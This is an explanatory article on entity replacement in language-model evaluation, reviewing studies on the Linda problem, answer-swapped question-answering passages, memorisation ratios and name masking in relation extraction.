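# Replacing names in text to test and improve language model reasoning

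## Why names can mislead a language model, and how they are replaced

Entity replacement swaps the named entities in a text (the particular people, places, organisations, works and dates it refers to) for others, consistently throughout. Researchers apply it to text given to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of writing. A model can sometimes answer a question from associations it learned with a name, without using the passage. If the answer changes when only the name does, it depended on something other than the passage.

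### The Linda problem

The best-known case is based on a puzzle that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. Readers must judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second option, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

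Textbooks and articles have repeated the puzzle ever since, so it has almost certainly appeared in the training data of large language models. A model that answers correctly may be applying the rule about probabilities, or it may have learned to associate the name Linda with the answer "bank teller". In the second case, changing the name could lead the model to answer incorrectly.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested that suspicion in *A Peek into Token Bias*. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes as a unit.) They generated 500 new conjunction problems and gave each one to nine models twice, once after a solved example of the Linda problem and once after a solved problem about a man called Bob. For each model, they counted the questions it got right only after Linda and those it got right only after Bob. If the choice of example makes no difference, the two counts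 should roughly match.

| Model | Right only after Linda | Right only after Bob | Accuracy lost with Bob (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | 19.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 64 | 22 | 8.4 |

Every model ran with and without chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Of the 18 resulting comparisons, 16 showed a statistically significant advantage for Linda. Oddly, GPT-4o showed a loss only when it reasoned before answering.

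This is weaker evidence about the name than it looks, because the story and the order of the options change too. Bob is a 29-year-old cyclist and environmental campaigner who might work for a renewable energy company. The correct option comes first in the Linda example and second in the Bob example. It also comes first in four of the five recipes that Jiang and colleagues used to generate their questions. If the options kept that order in the test, a model that merely copied the position of the example's answer would have done better after the Linda example. Models did worse with an unfamiliar example than with a famous one, but how much of that difference came from the name is unknown.

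Other experiments in the same study come closer to changing only the names. One took a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of twenty-five horses and replaced the horses with other animals, and GPT-4 and Claude became less accurate. Another replaced celebrities' names in conjunction problems with ordinary names (Taylor Swift became Lauren), which tended to improve accuracy. Out of 100 problems, Claude 3 Sonnet got 33 right only with the ordinary name and 4 right only with the celebrity's. Jiang and colleagues' table shows that they could reject the hypothesis of no effect in only 19 of 54 tests, although they write that they reject it throughout.

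### Newer models

Those models have since been replaced, and apparently nobody has rerun the Linda-and-Bob comparison on their successors, though several groups have run similar tests. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave a classic conjunction problem and an edited version to Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of written text. Jev got the original right in all 500 runs and the edited version wrong in all 500. Over 30 further scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time. The edit may have changed more than the name, and option order also mattered. Jev was right in 40% of runs when the longer option came first and in 52% when it came second.

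*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models from early 2026, including ChatGPT 5.4, on classic probability paradoxes and on versions with disguised stories. The models solved most of the classic versions almost perfectly, but scored over 20% lower on average on the disguised ones. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzles anyway, so the drop, if anything, understates the effect of the disguise. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), all nine models similarly did worse on questions that only look like riddles than on real, well-known riddles.

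Familiar wording can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a detail or two in famous puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, chameleons come in three colours, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. This is impossible with 13, 15 and 17 chameleons of each colour, but possible with 15, 15 and 17, because the two equal groups can pair off. Models often reproduced the solution to the hard version when given the easy one. Malek and colleagues then moved 64 such easy problems to new settings while keeping the logic, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans. All nine models they tested improved, with OpenAI's o1 rising from 50% to 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%.

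So the sensitivity to familiar puzzles was still there in 2026. None of these newer studies isolates the names, though; they change whole stories.

### What a model brings to a text

"Linda" is an example of a spurious cue, a feature of the text that often goes with the right answer but isn't a reason for it. Names can also mislead a model through parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than given in the prompt. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether Gates was related to Microsoft in that context as founder or as visitor. The model answered "founder", which he is, but the sentence only describes a visit.

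A knowledge conflict arises when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, for example by placing Apple's headquarters in Lisbon. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, defines this formally by splitting the prompt into a context *c* and a query *q*. The parametric knowledge of a model *M* is its answer to the query alone, *M*(*q*), whether or not that answer is true. A context conflicts with this knowledge if it contradicts the answer. The Gates sentence is a borderline case because a founder can also visit, so the stored fact is irrelevant but not contradicted.

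### Ways of replacing a name

The same sentence shows what the different kinds of replacement do.

| Replacement | Result | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99. | Everything, including the stored facts |
| Placeholder with a type | PERSON_1 went to ORGANISATION_1 Building 99. | Which entity is which, and what kind of thing each is |
| Single letter | A went to B Building 99. | Which entity is which |
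| Same-type substitution | Steve Jobs went to Google Building 99. | The types and natural English, but with stored facts about the new names |
| Invented name | Corvin Maldreth went to Brevantor Building 99. | Natural English and a hint of the types, with no stored facts |
| Nonsense string | Xqvrt Wlpkz went to Jhgtrbnq Building 99. | Which entity is which, and the look of a name |

Placeholders are neutral labels, and their usefulness depends on how much they reveal. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish "born in this city" from "born in this country" if the label shows only that something is a place. Same-type substitution keeps such information, but the new names can be just as misleading as the originals. If the random draw had produced Steve Jobs and Apple, the names would have biased the model toward "founder" as much as before. Invented names avoid this problem,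 provided they don't belong to anyone real.

### Rewriting a passage

Take a short passage with a question:

> Albert Einstein was born in Germany in 1879. The German physicist published his theory of special relativity at the age of 26. In what year did Einstein publish it?

The answer is 1905, and a model can supply it from memory without doing the sum. A version with invented names and new numbers might run:

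> Corvin Maldreth was born in Kelmora in 1862. The Kelmoran physicist published his theory of lattice drift at the age of 31. In what year did Maldreth publish it?

Getting from one to the other takes more than find-and-replace.

1. Find the names, by hand or with software that tags them. Anything overlooked stays behind as a clue. "Special relativity" points to Einstein almost as surely as the surname does, and "Building 99" might give away Microsoft.
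2. Group the mentions that refer to the same entity. "Albert Einstein", "Einstein" and "the German physicist" are one man, and a program that changes only the full name will leave two people in the story.
3. Choose the replacements. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, matched first names by gender so that the pronouns would still fit. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, looked up each invented name on Wikipedia and the web to make sure it didn't exist. They also wrote rules for numbers: events keep their order, the dead and injured still add up to the casualties, and nobody lives to 800.
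4. Change whatever depends on the names. Kelmora makes the physicist Kelmoran, and the answer key has to move from 1905 to 1893, or the scoring will punish a model for reading correctly.
5. Check that the text still makes sense. Yan and colleagues inspected 30 automatically renamed questions for each type of entity and found the substitution sound in 87% of cases for people and 97% for organisations and places. With an automatic pipeline, then, part of any drop may come from broken questions.

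### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A paired comparison tests a model on the original and rewritten versions of each problem and takes the difference in accuracy. If the model gets *a* of *n* problems right only in the original version and *b* right only in the rewritten one, the difference is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, because problems it gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, cancel out. For GPT-4 Turbo in the Linda study, this is (110 − 13)/500, or 19.4 points. To check whether chance could explain the difference, Jiang and colleagues divided *a* − *b* by √(*a* + *b*). The result is 97/√123, or about 8.7, and anything above about 2 is hard to attribute to chance. When one version has real names and the other has invented ones, the difference in accuracy is called the familiarity gap.

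A fair comparison uses the same questions with the original and replaced names, because questions differ in difficulty. Tighidet and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, CofCa, for using different questions for real and fictitious passages, since a difference in difficulty could explain the entire gap in results. Results also depend on which names are chosen. BERT, an early language model, answered 54.6% of TriviaQA questions about people correctly when Yan and colleagues inserted American names, and 44.8% when they inserted Chinese names. Averaging over several rewrites of each problem reduces the effect of any one choice of names.

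When a model's performance drops after names are replaced, most researchers' explanation is that the model had been using the names as a shortcut to the answer and can't work it out from the text. The wrong answers offer some evidence for this. If the passage now has a new answer and the model still gives the old one, it is drawing on memory. The memorisation ratio measures this by dividing the number of original answers by the number of answers that are either the original or the substitute.

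But names also carry information that a careful reader would use. When Wang and colleagues masked the names in relation extraction, where a model labels how two entities in a sentence are related, RoBERTa's F1 score on the ordinary test set fell from 71.1 to 61.4. F1 combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the relations it finds. The drop probably came partly from losing shortcuts and partly from losing legitimate clues, such as whether a name belonged to a city or a country, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

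Replacing names may also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to stored facts. Malek and colleagues asked models to pick the negation of a logical formula whose symbols were single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. On the most deeply nested formulas, switching from letters to random strings lowered o1's score from 75% to 62% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 80% to 62%. Letters are no more associated with facts about the world than random strings are, so stored facts don't explain the drop. Malek and colleagues attribute it to copying errors, since a long string is split into several tokens, and to training data in which logic exercises mostly use letters.

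Yan and colleagues separated some of these effects by replacing the answer names in TriviaQA passages with increasingly strange ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 73.4% with the original names to 59.0% with names from other answers in the same test set, 50.4% with names from public databases and 25.4% with random strings. Names from the same test set look as ordinary as the originals, so the first 14 points of the drop mostly reflect what BERT had stored about the original entity. The rest comes from the unfamiliarity of the new names. On SQuAD, whose questions people wrote to fit the passage, even random strings lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. Software had matched TriviaQA's passages to their questions by searching for the answer, without ensuring that the passages contained evidence for it. Yan and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to rely on names.

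Finally, the rewritten text may be incoherent. A passage that gives a new name for a capital city but still describes the old one is poor evidence, so a model can reasonably keep its stored answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), models resisted passages with a swapped name but accepted a false answer when the passage supporting it was newly written and coherent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares an earlier name-swapping study, in which 47% of answers held to memory, with one using fluent passages, in which 96% of answers followed the text. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The two studies were also years apart and used different models, so evidence quality may not explain the whole difference.

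### Testing, cleaning and training

Entity replacement serves three purposes, and a replacement that works well for one can work poorly for another. One purpose is to test what a model does without familiar names. A low score on such a test is useful as long as the rewritten problem is still solvable.

Other researchers replace names to clean a model's input before it answers, and for this purpose losing information is only a drawback. Wang and colleagues replaced the names in the Gates sentence with placeholders and told GPT-3.5 that the person could be Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, and that the company could be Google, Microsoft or Meta. The model now answered "visitor". They justify the method with a causal diagram in which names influence the answer directly. Its practical appeal is that it needs no access to the model's weights, but it also leaves the model as prone to the mistake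 as before.

Changing the model itself requires training. Developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and rewrite those examples so that particular names no longer predict the answers. They then need an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples that differ systematically from the training set. If the test uses the same kind of placeholder or invented name as the training set, the model may do well only because it has got used to the new labels.

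## Question answering with the answer changed in the passage

To keep memory from helping a model in a reading comprehension test, researchers have changed the passages in two ways. Some hide all the names, so that the model can't connect the passage to facts it has memorized. Others change only the answer in the passage, so that a model that relies on memory gets the question wrong.

### Shuffled names in news stories

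Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, hid the names in about 300,000 news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both websites summarise their stories in bullet points, and deleting a name from a bullet point turns it into a question about which name is missing. The method produced roughly a million questions, but some were far too easy because a reader could answer them without the story, such as "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X".

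Hermann and colleagues replaced every name with a numbered marker so that a model would need the story to answer the question. "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson" became "producer X will not press charges against ent212", and the answer, Oisin Tymon, became ent193. The program reassigned the numbers at random each time it loaded a story. Otherwise, a model might have learned during training that ent212 was a television presenter.

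Their best model found the missing name in 63.8% of the CNN questions, compared with 33.2% for always choosing the most frequent name in the story. They tested these models only on the anonymised stories, so the scores show how well a model could do without stored facts, but not how much it would have used those facts if the names had been left in.

The anonymisation also damaged some questions. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, went through 100 CNN questions by hand and judged 25 unanswerable or too ambiguous to answer with confidence. In 8 of the 25, the software had made mistakes about which mentions referred to the same entity. Hermann and colleagues give an example in which "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" received different markers. Their model chose the right woman but the wrong marker, so its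 answer was scored as an error. Another of their questions asks where a car bomb went off, but the story mentions a city, a district and a province, and the markers don't show which is which.

Chen, Bolton and Manning considered 75 of the questions answerable, and only 2 of those required more than one sentence of the story. Hiding the names forced models to use the text, but they mostly did so by finding the sentence that resembled the question.

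### Swapping the answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, kept the names and changed the answer in the passage. One of their questions asks who the US fought in World War I, and the passage says that the US declared war on Germany in April 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". The question is about what the passage says, so the correct answer became Taiwan, but the model still answered Germany.

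The procedure starts with a question *q*, an answer *a* and a passage *c*. Software checks whether *a* is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and drops the question if it is none of these. It then picks a substitute *a′*, replaces every mention of *a* in the passage with *a′*, and records *a′* as the new correct answer. The question and the rest of the passage stay the same.

Longpre and colleagues used four kinds of substitute. The examples below come from a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. The last column gives the share of passages in which human graders found the new name grammatical.

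| Kind of swap | Where the new answer comes from | Replacement for Saint Peter | Fluent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alias | Other names for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% |
| Corpus | Answers of the same type in the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Popularity | Entities of the same type, chosen by how many people look them up on Wikipedia | John Wayne | 98% |
| Type | Answers of a different type | the United Nations | 16% |

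An alias swap creates no knowledge conflict, so it shows the effect of changing only the wording. Corpus swaps are the standard test. Popularity swaps test whether a model is more likely to answer with a substitute that is famous, and type swaps deliberately produce nonsense. Graders identified the intended answer 80% to 87% of the time for alias, corpus and popularity swaps, compared with 91% for the original passages.

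To score the results, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer after the swap (*p*ₒ), how often it gave the substitute (*p*ₛ), and how often it answered something else. The memorisation ratio is

*M*_R = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ).

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, quote one of the results, in which 17% of answers were the original and 47% were the substitute. The ratio is 17/(17 + 47), or about 27%.

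The remaining 36% of answers don't count towards the ratio. A model that gave the original answer 1% of the time, the substitute 1% of the time and nonsense otherwise would have a ratio of 50%. Longpre and colleagues looked at 40 of these other answers to corpus swaps. About a fifth were the original or the substitute in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. In one example, the altered passage gives the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (the crazy chicken) as "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

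### When models fell back on memory

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. During fine-tuning, they paired each question with the top passage found by a search program, whether or not it contained the answer. In the tests, the passage always contained an answer, either the original or a swapped one.

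The results depended heavily on whether the original answer had appeared as an answer in T5's fine-tuning data. The memorisation ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. T5's pretraining data covered a large part of the web and must have contained many of the new answers, but knowledge from pretraining rarely overrode the passage, so most of the model's apparent world knowledge came from fine-tuning.

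That was less true of larger models. Longpre and colleagues compared versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion weights. As model size increased, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions with familiar answers. In the largest versions, it also rose on questions with unfamiliar answers.

The type of answer also mattered. When a type swap replaced a date or number with a name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. It accepted the substitute more readily when the original was a person, place or organisation. The first result is hard to call a failure, since a sensible reader told that a war began in "the United Nations" would also go with the year they remember. Longpre and colleagues note that this behaviour might offer some protection against misinformation. On questions with familiar answers, T5 also accepted famous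 substitutes more often than obscure ones.

Not every error came from memory. After alias swaps, both the old name and the new one counted as correct, but T5 gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Longpre and colleagues checked some of these other answers and found that 40% were correct but worded differently. They also tested RoBERTa, which in their set-up could only select words from the passage, so it could almost never repeat the original answer that the swap had removed. It still got at least 15% of the swapped questions wrong after answering the originals correctly, and 27% on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories that it hadn't trained on.

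### Training on swapped passages

Longpre and colleagues then copied every training passage that contained the right answer, made a corpus swap in each copy, and added the copies to the training set, which grew by about a quarter. The table compares T5 trained with and without these copies. Accuracy is measured on the unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
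| Natural Questions, already seen in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New questions, new answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The accuracy figures are better evidence than the memorisation ratio, because T5 was trained on the same kind of swap that the ratio measures. They come from ordinary passages, and the largest gains, 7.1 and 4.4 points, are on the questions least like the training set. On questions that had appeared in training, accuracy fell by 6.0 points (the paper prints 5.0), presumably because T5 had been answering some of them from memory.

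T5 may have improved partly because it was trained on more passages that contained the answer, whatever names were in them. The added copies all came from such passages, whereas many passages in the ordinary training set didn't contain the answer. In a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues found that training only on passages with the answer also reduced memorisation. Adding unaltered copies of the same passages would have separated this effect from the effect of changing the names, but the comparison was only with a training set that had no copies.

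### Many passages instead of one

Chen and colleagues (2022) argued that testing with a single passage was unrealistic, because question-answering systems of the time usually gave the model many. They replaced the answer in all the passages given to Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that reads up to 100 passages at once.

| Passages in training and in the test | Ratio on Natural Questions | Ratio on TriviaQA |
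| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The ratio depended on the number of passages used in training, not the number used in testing. A model trained with 100 passages and tested with one had a ratio of only 1.5% on Natural Questions. Training with one passage probably encouraged memorization because the top passage contained the answer to only 48.5% of the questions, and the model had little choice but to memorize the other answers. For 88.7% of the questions, at least one of the top 100 passages contained the answer, so a model trained with 100 passages could usually copy it from the text.

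The remaining memorisation came mostly from fine-tuning, as in the earlier study. When the answer was changed in every passage, the ratio on Natural Questions was 4.1% for answers that appeared in the fine-tuning data and 0.5% for those that didn't. On TriviaQA, it was 9.4% and 2.8%. Chen and colleagues warned that memorisation would not stay rare in models with much more stored knowledge.

Chen and colleagues swapped the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it. The model gave the original answer more often than the new one, by 52% to 25% on Natural Questions and by 59% to 15% on TriviaQA. They conclude that models use stored knowledge to choose between conflicting passages. But the two sets of passages may not have been equally credible, since one was intact and the other had a name inserted from elsewhere.

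A low memorisation ratio doesn't mean that a model has understood the passage. Chen and colleagues also left the answer in place and negated the sentences around it. For example, they changed a passage about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, to say that the team did not win its division in 1995, then asked when the team last won it. Even when every sentence containing the answer was negated, the model given 100 passages gave the old answer 71% of the time. It seems to have picked a name or date of the right kind near the right words, which is enough to score almost perfectly on a swapped passage.

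### Passages that contradict themselves

Swapping only the answer can also leave a passage incoherent. In an example from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produces a text that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. Under the memorisation ratio, this counts as ignoring the text, but most of the text still describes Washington.

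In the same study, ChatGPT wrote passages from scratch to support a false answer. When models saw only two such passages, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. When they saw one passage supporting the false answer and one supporting the answer they remembered, the ratio rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. The models rarely kept a remembered answer when nothing they were shown supported it. A passage with a swapped answer usually still contains details that support the original one.

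Besides the change in coherence, the invented passages include arguments for their claims. One says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's official website as proof. Swapping a name adds no such support, so some of the difference may be due to persuasion.

Choosing a substitute that resembles the original, as Wang and colleagues do in relation extraction, makes a swap less jarring. So does replacing every name instead of only the answer. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose towards half, and partly recovered beyond that.

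The experiments with swapped answers described so far date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are long out of date, but the coherence objection has held up on newer ones. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models, from GPT-2 to the recent Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They then replaced the false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. The probability of the answer given in the text rose in every model, by a median of 0.19. As in the 2021 study, larger models tended to rely more on memory.

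Other results in the same study suggest that any single memorisation figure may depend heavily on how the prompt is written. In Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the text from 29% to 93%. Similar filler often had the opposite effect in the newer model families. Rewording the question had an even larger effect. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with the opening of a sentence, "Of course, the capital of Poland is", shifted the share of remembered answers by as much as 95 percentage points.

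Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without any false statement in the prompt. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they followed a false statement about an author, they had no memorized answer to override. A low ratio can therefore result from missing knowledge as well as from careful reading. Using only questions that a model can answer without a passage would solve this problem, but Longpre and colleagues selected questions that T5 could answer when given a passage.

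### A large training set that nobody has trained on

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, April 2026) applied the 2021 method on a much larger scale. Its dataset is meant for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and gives them to a model along with the question. It is meant to teach models to follow those documents when they conflict with the model's memory.

The method turned 99,094 of 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA (56.7%) into swapped examples. Most of the other 75,546 were discarded because the method only handles named entities. In 64% of the discarded questions, the software couldn't match the answer to a name, date or number in the passage, often because the answer was a description or a common noun. For another 16% it found no suitable replacement, and 18% had no passage to begin with. The training set therefore doesn't cover questions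 that ask why or how something happened.

Ju and colleagues checked 200 examples, all from SQuAD, and all of them passed. The checks were mechanical and covered whether the new name was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed and its length was still reasonable. The passages can still contradict themselves, as in two examples from TriviaQA. In one, the actor David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois", and the same swap produced a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. In the other, the answer should have changed from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the passage as printed still names the Maldives. The software also leaves pronouns and abbreviations unchanged, so "he" may now refer to a woman.

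Ju and colleagues neither trained nor tested a model on the data, and they list this among the paper's limitations. An AI research agent built the dataset and drafted the paper under human supervision. Faithfulness-QA shows that swapped passages take little computing to produce, since the whole process took about five and a half hours on one computer without a graphics processor. The evidence that such passages help still comes from the experiment with T5.

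### What happens to stored facts

Training a model to follow its passage could also teach it to ignore facts it has already learned. Longpre and colleagues could not have detected this, because they gave T5 a relevant passage with every question. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied questions that require both the given text and stored facts. For example, to answer "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model has to combine the premise with the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If the premise moves New York to Canada instead, the model should ignore it and answer France.

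They first taught small models an artificial network of facts, until the models could combine two facts to answer questions they hadn't seen. Then they fine-tuned the models on counterfactual questions, with equal numbers whose premise changed the first fact, the second fact or something irrelevant. The models quickly learned to repeat whatever entity the premise mentioned. This is correct when the premise changes the second fact, as in the Paris question, where the answer is Italy. The models never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, which need only stored facts, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning examples.

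Yamin and colleagues describe this as damage to stored knowledge. To check whether any fine-tuning would have caused it, they trained the same kind of model to write out the intermediate step of ordinary, factual questions, and it scored 100%. So the counterfactual questions caused the problem, rather than fine-tuning in general. But the test doesn't show whether the models lost the facts or merely stopped using them.

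The evidence from full-sized models is mixed. After fine-tuning on counterfactual questions, Llama 3.1 8B did worse when the premise was irrelevant, but GPT-4o, which had only 160 training examples, did better. When the premise contradicted its knowledge, GPT-4o scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning barely helped. Some of those questions are debatable, though. In one, the model must assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand and then decide whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is yes, but the standard prompt also invited the model to go beyond the given context, so it could reasonably say no.

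These results suggest that fine-tuning a model on Faithfulness-QA alone is risky. Every altered passage contains the answer that the model should give, so copying a name from the passage is always the right strategy, and no example rewards the model for recognising that a passage is irrelevant. Adding irrelevant passages may not be enough, since they made up a third of the small models' examples and did not solve the problem. Mixing the counterfactual questions into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, did work. Accuracy then approached 100% even on the hardest of the three types, and it rose faster when a special marker identified the counterfactual questions. Yamin and colleagues showed this only for small models and artificial facts, and doing the same with a large model would mean repeating the most expensive part of training.

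## Relation extraction with similar people and organisations

Relation extraction turns sentences into database entries. A model gets a sentence with two marked entities, a subject and an object, and picks the relation between them from a fixed list that includes "no relation". "Bill Gates founded Microsoft" should give "founder", and "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" should give "visitor". When Wang, Mo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the second sentence, it wrongly answered "founder".

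Replacing a name changed the correct answer in the experiments with swapped answers, but it should not do so in relation extraction. For example, anyone who goes to a company's building is a visitor, whatever their name. But a name also shows what type of thing it refers to, which the model may need. Most of the methods below try to remove information the model has memorised about an individual while keeping information about the type.

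### What the names contribute

The standard test is TACRED, which has 106,264 examples and 42 possible labels. About 80% are labelled "no relation". *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) measured how well BERT did on TACRED with different parts of the input hidden.

| What BERT saw | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| The sentence with its names | 68.3 |
| The sentence with each name replaced by its type | 68.6 |
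| The sentence with the names replaced by "subject" and "object" | 57.0 |
| The two names and nothing else | 46.6 |
| The two types and nothing else | 27.7 |

A score of 46.6 without any sentence means that many of the answers can be guessed from the names alone. But BERT did just as well with types as with names, so most of the useful information in a name was the type.

The errors show that names can also mislead a model or give it information it needs. For a woman "born in Washington state", the model given names predicted that she lived there, because residence was the only relation Washington had in the training data. The model given types failed to recognise that "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" were the same boy, which the names make obvious. Peng and colleagues also sampled the errors that BERT made only when it had neither names nor types. In 42% of them, the sentence stated the relation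 clearly and BERT got it wrong. In the other 58%, the sentence had become ambiguous or unanswerable. For example, a reader can't identify Silsby's religion from "the leader of the Baptist group, Laura Silsby" if the word "Baptist" is hidden.

Masking usually means replacing a name with a marker that gives its role and type, such as "subject, person". *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction* (Zhou and Chen, 2021) reports that the large version of RoBERTa scored 60.9 with masked names and 71.4 with the names kept between punctuation marks. The smaller BERT, a closely related model, scored slightly higher with masked names (69.6) than with the names kept (68.7). Since masking hides the same information from both models, lost information can't be the main reason for RoBERTa's drop.

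Zhou and Chen attribute this to the markers being new tokens, which start with random values and have to be learned during fine-tuning. When they left the names in and added type labels, RoBERTa scored 71.0 with labels made of new tokens and 74.6 with labels made of ordinary words and punctuation. So RoBERTa's poor results with masking, including those below, may come largely from the markers.

### Renaming until the model fails

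Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, turned the TACRED test set into a harder one called ENTRED. In the original, only 420 different names serve as subjects across 15,509 examples, and one company, ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270. Wang, Hooi and colleagues also filtered out the more than 10% of examples that had errors in how entities were marked, such as one that marked Bank of America as a person.

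They replaced only people and organisations, with names of the same type from a Wikipedia list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations. The procedure is a loop:

1. Run the model and collect the examples it gets right.
2. Give those examples new random names and go back to step 1, for up to 200 rounds.

LUKE, a model that learned representations of entities as well as words, fell from an F1 of 72.7 to 45.0. IRE, which is Zhou and Chen's RoBERTa with type labels, fell from 74.6 to 49.3. These are relative drops of 38% and 34%, although the paper gives 44% for LUKE.

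These are worst-case figures because of the loop. Suppose a model misreads a sentence with only 1% of names, and each draw is independent. Its chance of reading the sentence correctly in all 200 draws is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. It would therefore fail on 87% of such sentences, even though it is right 99% of the time with a randomly drawn name. Given this, LUKE's remaining 45.0 isn't bad.

Wang, Mo and colleagues later reported a much smaller drop. Their RoBERTa with type labels scored the same 74.6 on the original test and 68.9 on ENTRED, nearly 20 points more than IRE. The most likely reason is that names that cause errors in one trained model often don't cause them in another, even one of the same design.

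Some of the replacements also damaged the text. In one of the paper's examples, a woman named Arline Kercher testifies about her daughter's death, and LUKE correctly finds that the two are parent and child. The replacement renames them Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen. They no longer share a surname, and Matti is a man's name, so LUKE's answer of "no relation" is an understandable mistake. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using sentences written to contain enough evidence for the answer whatever the name is.

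### Subtracting the answer that names alone give

A year before ENTRED, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, had proposed a correction called CoRE that leaves the names in and needs no retraining. It runs the trained model three times: on the full sentence, on the names with everything else masked, and with everything masked. Each run gives every relation a score, and CoRE combines them:

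*Y*_final = *Y*_full − λ₁*Y*_names − λ₂*Y*_blank.

The second term is what the model would predict from the names, and the third is its general tendency to predict some relations over others. A search on held-out data sets the two weights, each between −2 and 2.

In one TACRED sentence, farmhands demand that a woman called Bibi convert to Islam, and she refuses. RoBERTa labelled Islam as Bibi's religion, and it gave the same answer from the names alone. It also did this more than half the time when its answer was a job title, an employer or an origin. To see how the subtraction works, suppose that "religion" scores 5.0 and "no relation" 4.2 on the full sentence about Bibi, and 3.0 and 0.5 on the names alone. With λ₁ at 0.5 and λ₂ at 0, the final scores are 3.5 and 3.95, so "no relation" wins. CoRE did correct this example when it was tested.

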